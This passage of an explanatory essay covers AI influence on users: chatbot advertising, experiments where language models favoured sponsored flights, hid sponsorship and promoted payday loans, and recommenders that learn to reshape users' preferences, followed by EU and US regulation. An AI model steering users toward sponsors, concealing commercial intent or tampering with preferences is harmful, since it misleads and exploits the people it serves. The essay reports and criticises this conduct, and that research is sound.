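Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simple grid world. The designer had rewarded a robot for reaching a target and preferring dirt to grass, but had not considered that there might be lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while the uncertain robot mostly avoided it. But the uncertain robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones, and rewarding clicks is a systematic error. The agent must also be able to recognise that it has met something new. The robot could do this because lava looked different to its sensors, but a misleading headline can look just like an honest one.

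Burr and colleagues discuss this method as a way of estimating the user's goals from their behaviour, but in the 2017 paper the agent infers the designer's goal from the reward that the designer wrote. The difference matters when the deployer and the user want different things. If the deployer really wants clicks, an agent that correctly infers this will show the misleading headline.

An agent could instead infer the user's goals, but Burr and colleagues doubt that it can separate a user's wants from their weaknesses using behaviour alone. They also suggest that some users may not have a single "real goal" to discover. Even an agent that knew exactly what people want would sometimes have to favour one person over another. In a ride-sharing app, for example, the passenger wants a low fare and the driver wants a high one.

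## Chatbots that earn money from sponsors

Like a ride-sharing app, a chatbot that carries advertising serves two groups with different interests, the people who ask for advice and the companies that pay to reach them. The type of influence it has on users depends largely on whether payment can affect its answers or only the ads shown beside them.

### Where the adverts appear

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October it offered them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Users may see adverts on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive plans.

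According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a labelled advert can appear below an answer or while ChatGPT is generating an image. A separate system chooses the advert, based partly on its relevance to the conversation and partly on advertisers' bids. OpenAI states that advertisers cannot shape or rank the answers, and that ChatGPT cannot see an advert unless the user shares it. The company keeps adverts out of conversations about health, mental health and politics.

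ChatGPT uses the conversation to choose adverts, but OpenAI says the adverts do not affect the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that advertisers can pay per view as well as per click. This gives OpenAI some reason to prolong conversations, though its stated policy is not to optimise for time spent.

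Microsoft shows adverts in Copilot, separate from the answer. Google can place adverts above or below the generated summaries in its search results, called AI Overviews, and in some countries inside them. Anthropic has promised that Claude will show no adverts or sponsored links, and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views and clicks, but not users' conversations. Ordinary web tracking can still reveal information about chats. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 popular chatbots and found that 15 shared conversation links or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services.

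A relevant advert below an unbiased answer is an offer to trade, since it adds an option and takes only a little of the user's attention. Users of the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. This attaches a condition to refusing adverts, as with Meta's less personalised adverts. Whether it leaves users worse off depends on whether the baseline is the earlier free service or no service at all.

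### Twenty-three models and a hint to favour sponsors

A deployer could also let sponsorship influence a chatbot's answers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models, each acting as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, named some sponsoring airlines and suggested giving them priority, without requiring it. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward particular airlines could not explain the results.

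Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the spread suggests that deployers cannot assume one model will behave like another.

The users' messages also contained hints about their wealth, such as their occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed rich and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for rich users by 17.5 points and had no clear effect on the rate for poor ones.

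Wu and colleagues then stated the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the other one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. α is the model's general leaning towards sponsors, while β and γ are the weights it gives to the user's loss and to the company's commission. Dividing by wealth makes the same loss matter less for a richer user. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000.

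Most models responded to the user's loss, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. The booking agent in the earlier example, by contrast, preselected flight B because it earned £40. The experiment did not reward models for making a sale. They acted on a hint and adjusted to what the user could afford, but not always. When users had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. A model trained to maximise commission might behave quite differently.

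*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objected that the experiment showed only that models follow instructions. It also questioned whether the cheapest flight is always the best, since a rich traveller may be happy to pay more for a better airline. But the sponsors were chosen at random, so users would have paid more without getting a better airline on average.

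Following instructions also does not fully explain why the models recommended sponsors. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini in most cases recommended sponsors more often than before, and in many cases over 90% of the time. However, the blog is right that the experiment is not evidence that ChatGPT steers its users today.

### Few lies and many omissions

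In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and how it described that flight. A third experiment covered sponsored study services and payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. Together, the experiments covered seven situations in which the interests of user and company conflict:

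| Situation | Closest type | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending one of two equal products, where the sponsor's costs more | Nudging, or deception if the user thinks the advice is impartial | 18 of 23 favoured the sponsor more than half the time |
| User has already chosen a non-sponsored product | None | All sometimes raised the sponsored one, GPT-5.1 in 81% to 94% of trials |
| Describing both products | Deception if the description is false, nudging if it only flatters | No false facts found, but Grok 4.1 Fast flattered the sponsor about 95% of the time |
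| Mentioning that a product is sponsored | Deception by omission | Left out 65% of the time on average |
| Mentioning a drawback, here the price | Deception by omission | Left out 21% of the time on average |
| Doing a task that a sponsor also offers to do | Coercion if the chatbot withholds its help | None withheld help, but several also advertised the sponsor |
| Recommending a harmful sponsored service | None | All except Claude Opus 4.5 suggested payday loans over 60% of the time |

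The figures for flattery and omission cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. An impartial assistant would describe that flight more favourably at most half the time, because sponsors were chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever flattered the sponsor and never hid a price, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of these replies. The users had not asked about sponsorship, but leaving it out still gives them a false belief about why the assistant mentioned the flight.

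Two of the situations don't fit neatly into any one type. When a chatbot brings up a flight the user didn't ask for, it adds an option, as trading does, but the flight costs more and offers nothing extra. The user can still book their first choice, though they may have to reply again first, which would be a very mild condition under the 2018 definition.

Recommending a payday loan is harder to classify because coercion, deception, trading and nudging describe how an agent influences someone, not how much harm results. A chatbot could state the interest rate accurately, leave every other option open and still recommend a ruinous loan to a desperate person. Wertheimer's idea of exploitation describes this better than any of the four types.

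### A short request that removed the effect

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten did so more often for users who seemed rich.

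The size of the commission again made little difference. Whether the site earned 1%, 10% or 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of users who had $500 and around 90% of those who had $200,000.

Both teams used another language model to classify the replies, and the results depended on which model they used. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as the classifier and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. The results varied even more for hidden sponsorship, which two of the three classifiers found in about a third of replies and the other found in only 5%. The evidence that models often conceal sponsorship is therefore weaker than the evidence that they recommend sponsors.

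Maier and colleagues also tested four short requests that a user could add to their message:

| Request | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
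| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request asks for both the cheapest acceptable flight and a table, but asking for the cheapest flight alone worked nearly as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models tend to follow a clear rule than that tables protect people. That rule is easy to state when comparing two similar flights, but much harder when choosing a hotel or a lawyer. The message in the experiment also listed both flights. A real deployer could omit the cheaper one, and then no request to the chatbot would reveal it.

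Payday loans were the exception. The two OpenAI models promoted them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that neither comparison sites nor better-informed users would solve this problem, because someone in distress cannot shop around. They tested the four requests only on flights, so it is unknown whether a similar request would help a borrower. They also counted any reply containing words such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if it was a warning. They estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the results by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to be sure.

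### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied the effect on real choices. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the titles were sponsored. The last column shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books afterwards. People who noticed no bias were scored as zero.

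| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first on a search page made little difference to how often people chose them, but a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled that rate. Labelling the books as sponsored reduced the chatbot's rate by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its intent, it was less persuasive, but the rate was still 18 percentage points higher than with the search page.

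These readers may not have lost anything. Sponsored books were no worse on average, and people who had spoken to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. After learning about the sponsorship, a net 5% or so of them changed their minds and took the money. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect choices between free books, but people would probably think harder before paying $1,350 for a flight.

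In an earlier study with older models, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that in some versions worked product mentions into its answers. Participants rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. When the adverts carried a "Sponsored" link, about half the participants missed it. Once participants knew about the adverts, they found them manipulative and intrusive. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that users accept this kind of advertising.

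Adverts that are separate from a chatbot's answer may bother people less. OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that its adverts had no effect on its measures of trust and that few users dismissed them. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues collected 18,576 judgments of answers that differed only in where an advert appeared. People generally liked an answer less when its advert was easier to notice. Labelling the advert shifted their preference towards placing it at the end, where ChatGPT puts its adverts. Advertisers presumably prefer the more visible positions.

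### Agents that shop for the user

Sponsorship can also influence an agent that buys on someone's behalf. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) varied whom a shopping agent worked for, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The main finding, according to the title of an earlier version cited in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), is that assigning a role to a language model can itself produce a bias towards sponsors. If so, a deployer might create this bias without asking for it, just by telling the agent that it works for the shop.

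Sponsored listings can also influence an agent that works for the buyer. In *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol always bought the best product when a simulated shop had no sponsored listings, but did so 63.3% of the time when the shop added them near the top of its search results. The agent never bought one inferior product in 60 trials, but bought it 48 times after the researchers moved it into a sponsored position. The listings were labelled, so the agent had the information it needed to discount them.

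*Selective Elicitation* describes a less visible way to influence users, through the choice of questions an agent asks. A hotel assistant that asks about pools and sea views but never about budget will tend to recommend expensive hotels, even if everything it tells the user is true. In the 2018 taxonomy, this is a nudge.

### Free access and its price

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for free access. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) reported that adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to fund a free service for over a billion weekly users. Many of those people could not or would not pay for a subscription. OpenAI also argues that adverts can show people useful products they would not otherwise have found, which would make the adverts themselves trades.

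The second argument depends on how well the adverts match what people want. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that adverts appeared in unrelated conversations, and that they drew clicks at a reasonable rate but ran into problems after the click. An irrelevant advert does the user little harm, but it is hardly a useful offer.

The argument that adverts keep chatbots free is stronger, but it supports showing adverts beside the answer better than it supports letting sponsors pay to influence the answer. If a subscription without adverts cost $10 a month, a user who followed one biased recommendation and overpaid by $750 for a flight would lose more than six years' subscription fees. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who defends advertising as a way to widen access should also account for how much worse the advice becomes.

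Another proposal is to separate advising buyers from selling to them. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay on the buyer's side, even if it looks like a poor salesperson. Companies that want to sell through conversation would run their own agents, which would disclose their commercial role and have access to verified product facts. Users would then know which agent worked for whom, though a sales agent could still exploit users' biases.

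### What disclosure can and cannot do

American law treats undisclosed sponsorship as deception. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 FTC complaint against LendEDU, a loan comparison site, as an example of a ranking that looks objective but depends on payment. As with clickbait, correcting the impression later may not be enough, so a chatbot that promotes a flight and mentions the sponsor only at checkout could still be deceptive.

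The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as a misleading omission when the context does not make that intent obvious. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that do not clearly disclose paid adverts or payment for a higher ranking. Lawmakers wrote that ban with lists of links in mind, and courts have not yet settled how it applies to a chatbot that names a single product in a sentence. The broader rule on commercial intent probably covers that case.

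Disclosure corrects the false belief that the advice is independent, but users still don't learn what independent advice would have been. Readers in the e-book experiment mostly chose as if the labels were absent. Disclosure helps even less if nobody reads it, which may happen when agents shop on users' behalf. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices with what a user is willing to pay and then buy with stored payment details, with very little human involvement.

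Some critics therefore want AI agents to owe users a fiduciary duty of loyalty, like the one lawyers and trustees owe their clients. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for this standard, and adds that if such systems are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty, as companies might object, that is a reason not to deploy them. The duty would be hard to apply to close calls, such as whether a rich traveller would prefer the more expensive airline. But it would cover the payday loan, because an adviser who has to act in the client's interest cannot justify recommending a ruinous loan by disclosing the sponsor.

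## Lasting changes to what users believe and want

Coercion, deception, trading and nudging influence one choice at a time, but users, like the agent, also learn from each visit. What they see changes their beliefs (P in the expected-utility formula), and what they enjoy changes what they want next (U). Burr and colleagues call lasting changes of this kind second-order effects. In their account, nobody plans these changes; they are a side effect of rewarding the agent for immediate clicks.

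A recommender can give a user false beliefs even if everything it shows them is true. Suppose 2% of the day's news stories are about burglary, but the recommender fills 20% of a user's feed with them because the user tends to click on them. People tend to treat a feed as a fair sample of the news, when it is a sample of what they are likely to click on. This user could come to believe that burglary is more common than it is.

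### Reinforcing and self-limiting feedback

When a search engine answers a question, the visit usually ends because the user no longer needs anything. Burr and colleagues use this as an example of negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that reverses it. In positive feedback, the response adds to the change, as when one video makes the user want another, and watching that one leads the recommender to offer more of the same.

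Positive feedback does not have to grow forever. Suppose a recommender begins to show someone one extra political video a week, and each extra video they watch leads to r more the following week, because their interest has grown and the agent has noticed. The number of extra videos per week then approaches

1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the user ends up watching 2 extra videos a week, and if r is 0.9, 10 extra. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps rising until the user runs out of time or patience. If r is negative, the feedback is self-limiting because each video uses up some of the user's interest. At −0.5, the one extra video a week shrinks to about 0.67.

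The full effect of a strong loop takes a long time to appear. With r at 0.9, the user would be watching only 4.1 extra videos after five weeks, less than half the eventual number. A short experiment can therefore badly underestimate a slow change.

Burr and colleagues mention a Facebook experiment in which Adam Kramer and co-authors (2014) hid some of the positive posts in people's feeds for a week. Those people then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Burr and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop might amplify such effects in the most susceptible users. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers decided in advance how much to hide and did not let the feed respond to people's moods.

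### Why an agent may gain by changing its users

Side effects can become profitable if the agent's reward covers a long period. Suppose a user wants news on half their evenings and comedy on the other half, and the agent cannot tell which evening is which. The user clicks half the time, whichever it recommends. The agent could instead recommend videos about a feud between two celebrities. At first the user clicks on only 40% of these, but after ten evenings they are so interested that they click on 90%, whatever their mood.

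An agent rewarded only for tonight's click would never recommend the feud. Over n evenings, where n is more than 10, the expected clicks are:

- Serving the user's existing tastes: 0.5n
- Changing their tastes: (0.4 × 10) + 0.9(n − 10) = 0.9n − 5

Changing the user's tastes gets the agent more clicks than leaving them alone when the number of evenings, n, is above 12.5. Over 100 evenings, the agent gets 85 clicks instead of 50 because the user has become easier to predict.

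Measuring results over a longer period is a common remedy for clickbait, since misled readers come back less often. It also gives an agent an incentive to change a user's tastes, even if the results are poor at first. A simple bandit algorithm would probably abandon the attempt after a few bad results, but reinforcement learning methods can credit an early action with rewards that arrive much later.

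*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, simulates a news recommender whose users become more polarised when they see certain political posts. The recommender learns to polarise users early on, because they then reliably click on partisan posts.

Micah Carroll and co-authors (2022) proposed a way to check for this before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, and penalised the recommender for causing changes outside a range they considered safe. One way to set that range is to estimate how users' preferences would have drifted without the recommender. In simulations, the penalised recommender avoided manipulating users and still achieved good engagement.

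In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. The results show that the incentive exists and that an ordinary learning method can find it, but finding out how easily real people's preferences shift would require evidence from real people.

### Filter bubbles and political beliefs

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the narrow selection of content that personalisation might show each person. Burr and colleagues describe how a filter bubble could lead to polarisation. A user reads slightly partisan articles, the recommender offers more of them, the user's views move in that direction, and they begin to click on articles that are more partisan. For this to happen, personalisation has to narrow what people see, and the narrower selection has to change what they believe.

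The early studies that Burr and colleagues cite give only weak support to either step. Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic (2015), who worked at Facebook, studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Facebook's ranking algorithm reduced the news people saw from the other side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. People's choice of friends had a larger effect. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao (2016) examined the web browsing of 50,000 Americans. Articles people reached through social networks and search engines were more ideologically segregated than those they reached directly, but these routes also exposed them to more material from the side they liked less.

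Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet, including those over 75. Burr and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that personalisation may be contributing to polarisation, but the finding is better evidence against that suggestion.

Much larger experiments followed around the 2020 US election, when Meta and outside academics changed what consenting users saw. Andrew Guess and co-authors (2023) replaced the ranked feed with posts in time order for three months, for random groups drawn from about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and co-authors (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for a random group drawn from some 23,000 Facebook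 users. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

Leaving the platforms made little difference either. Hunt Allcott and co-authors (2024) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and found no significant effect on polarisation. But an earlier study by Allcott and other colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook around the 2018 midterm elections made people's policy views somewhat less polarised.

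These experiments are strong evidence that a feed does not transform adults' politics within a few months. They are weaker evidence about how those adults came to hold their views, because most had used the platforms for years. Around the election, Facebook also introduced emergency measures against misinformation, so its ordinary feed may have been less harmful than usual during the study.

Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. This changed participants' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

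Germain Gauthier and co-authors (2026) assigned about 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed took more conservative positions on some questions, such as the war in Ukraine. Those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking stopped.

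This asymmetry may explain part of the disagreement with the 2020 results. Switching off an algorithm for an experiment does not erase what people have already learned or remove the accounts they already follow. X also has different owners and users from Facebook, so we can't assume that Facebook's feed once had the same effect.

### Habits and self-control

An agent changes a user's utilities if using it today makes them want it more tomorrow. Burr and colleagues compare some interfaces to gambling machines, which pay out unpredictably. Someone who pulls down a screen to refresh it does not know whether a new message will appear, and that uncertainty may be part of the attraction. Burr and colleagues also borrow the neuroscientist David Redish's idea of a "failure mode". Heroin produces euphoria by stimulating receptors that evolved to recognise valuable things, and an agent might likewise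 exploit a reward system that is working normally. In 2018, they thought there was too little evidence to know whether agents did this.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested separately for habits and self-control problems. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. One randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. They used these apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day, about a third as large, and in the three weeks after that it was 12 minutes. A reduction that persists without payment is what one would expect if use is habit-forming.

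Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits on their own future use. They had no financial reason to set them, yet having the option reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. People with perfect self-control would not need such limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from a model of these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people spent their time. There is stronger evidence that the effect of payment lasted after the payments ended and that people wanted limits.

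People also underestimated how much they would use their phones in future. This is evidence against the idea in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users foresee their own weakness and stay away from a platform once it stops benefiting them.

### The dispute over "addiction"

A habit is not necessarily an addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but no equivalent diagnosis exists for social media. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the phrase "addictive design" for this reason. It argues that regulators confuse addiction with attention, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

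Some research supports the first part of this objection. Liam Satchell and co-authors adapted a typical social media addiction questionnaire to ask about time spent with friends offline, and 69% of participants qualified as addicted to their friends. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) found that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. People they prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it.

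The objection is a weaker argument against regulating the features themselves. A person with no disorder can still lose an hour a day to something they would rather not do, and consumer law already protects people from much smaller losses. A recommender can also try thousands of sequences to find the one that keeps a particular person watching, unlike a book, which is the same for every reader. "Habit-forming" would be a more accurate word for what the experiments measured.

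### Trials of regular chatbot use

In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and co-authors at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They assigned each person a text version or one of two voices, and personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

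Another 2025 study, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, comes closer to identifying a cause because it varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, in trials with more than 3,500 people. People who kept talking to relationship-seeking versions enjoyed them less over time, but became more attached and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

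Because people were randomly assigned to versions, the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want. It also separates wanting from liking, which most measures of engagement cannot do. A deployer that looked only at how often people came back would have considered the result a success. The changes are far from clinical addiction, and a month is too short to know whether they would last.

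### Which self should count

Satisfaction is normally evidence that someone has benefited, but that evidence is worth much less if the agent has changed what satisfies them. In the celebrity feud example, suppose a news or comedy video that suits the user's mood is worth 3 to them at the start, while a video about the feud is worth 1. After the agent has changed their tastes, they would put the feud at 4 and news or comedy at 1. Over 100 evenings, the totals are:

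| What the agent does | Valued by the earlier self | Valued by the later self |
|---|---|---|
| Serves existing tastes (50 videos) | 150 | 50 |
| Changes tastes (85 videos) | 85 | 340 |

A user surveyed at the end would give the agent an excellent score, but the same user would have told it to stop if they had known at the start what was coming.

Always siding with the earlier self would rule out a lot that people value. Someone who finds opera dull may come to love it after a patient introduction, and few would say this had wronged them. Siding with the later self, though, rewards an agent for making people love whatever is cheapest to supply. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing decisions that may change their values give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. This is reasonable when people choose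 for themselves, but riskier as a rule for an agent, which could gain by turning users into people who are easy to please.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should pursue when it can influence what people want. Each either permitted influence that seemed clearly bad or made the system too cautious to be of much use. Comparing users with how they would have changed anyway is also difficult, because nobody can observe what their tastes would have been without the recommender they use every day.

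John Christman instead looked at how a desire develops, arguing in 1991 that it is a person's own if they did not resist the process, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. A person who signs up for an introduction to opera easily passes this test. The user who now loves the feud probably fails it, since they would be unlikely to accept a plan to make them more predictable. Christman's approach seems the most useful of these for judging agents, because a deployer can describe the process to users and ask them about it before it begins. The limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment similarly let people decide in advance how much they could do later.

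### European cases against TikTok

Regulators have mostly avoided these philosophical questions by focusing on features that prolong use. In 2024, TikTok agreed under the Digital Services Act to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave people points for watching videos. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, so regulators can act against harm that builds up over many visits.

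In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Act. It objected that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

A second set of preliminary findings, in July, concerned the protection of minors, and a third, on 6 November, concerned the feedback loop. The Commission objected that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU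 Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the finding also has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop relying on viewing time (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). This would change the agent's reward, whereas a ban on endless scrolling would only remove one of its methods. The Commission considers TikTok's existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

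### American jury verdicts

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over compulsive use have focused on design. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube heavily since childhood. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for her compulsive use and the damage to her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, and both companies said they would appeal. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

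The case was a test for thousands of similar claims. The verdict does not establish that such features harm most users, because the jury decided only what had happened to one person. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled people about children's safety on its platforms, so the alleged conduct was closer to deception than to a second-order effect.

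### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Parliament called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023. The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative part.

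The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the "data and attention economy". Article 17 of the new text would require companies to let users switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using a service many days in a row, and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this duty as covering both features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use and features that could reasonably be expected to encourage it. A company could therefore not avoid the duty by arguing that its agent had found the feature by trial and error.

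The proposal has stricter rules for games. It would ban paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes, for under-18s. Games would have to disclose the odds to adults and let every player turn loot boxes off.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act's text treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". The Commission's guidance already took this view, but a regulation would make it binding. Consumer law could then clearly apply to someone who buys nothing and loses only time.

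Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. In some cases that affect many countries, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as a short time to redesign so many interfaces. None of this is law yet, because the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text.

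The main dispute about Article 17 is over who has to act. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable these features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that confusing settings will exhaust people and then discredit the law, as cookie banners did. She notes that 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. People who answer consultations are hardly typical, but the evidence on habits supports her concern. Voluntary limits reduced phone use by about 16% in an experiment that presented them to people directly. A switch deep in a settings menu would probably do less, and people who underestimate their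 own habits have the least reason to look for it.

If the features were off by default, people who enjoy autoplay could turn it on with a click or two, but this would not change how the agent is rewarded. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, an agent that loses autoplay will still earn more by finding another way to keep people watching.

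## Manipulation, argument and other ways to divide influence

A booking agent could also move a user from flight A to flight B by telling them something true. Suppose the 60% cancellation risk that the agent invented in the earlier example is real, and the user does not know about it. The agent mentions the risk and links to the airline's records, and the user switches to B. The user is better off with B, and the agent still earns its commission.

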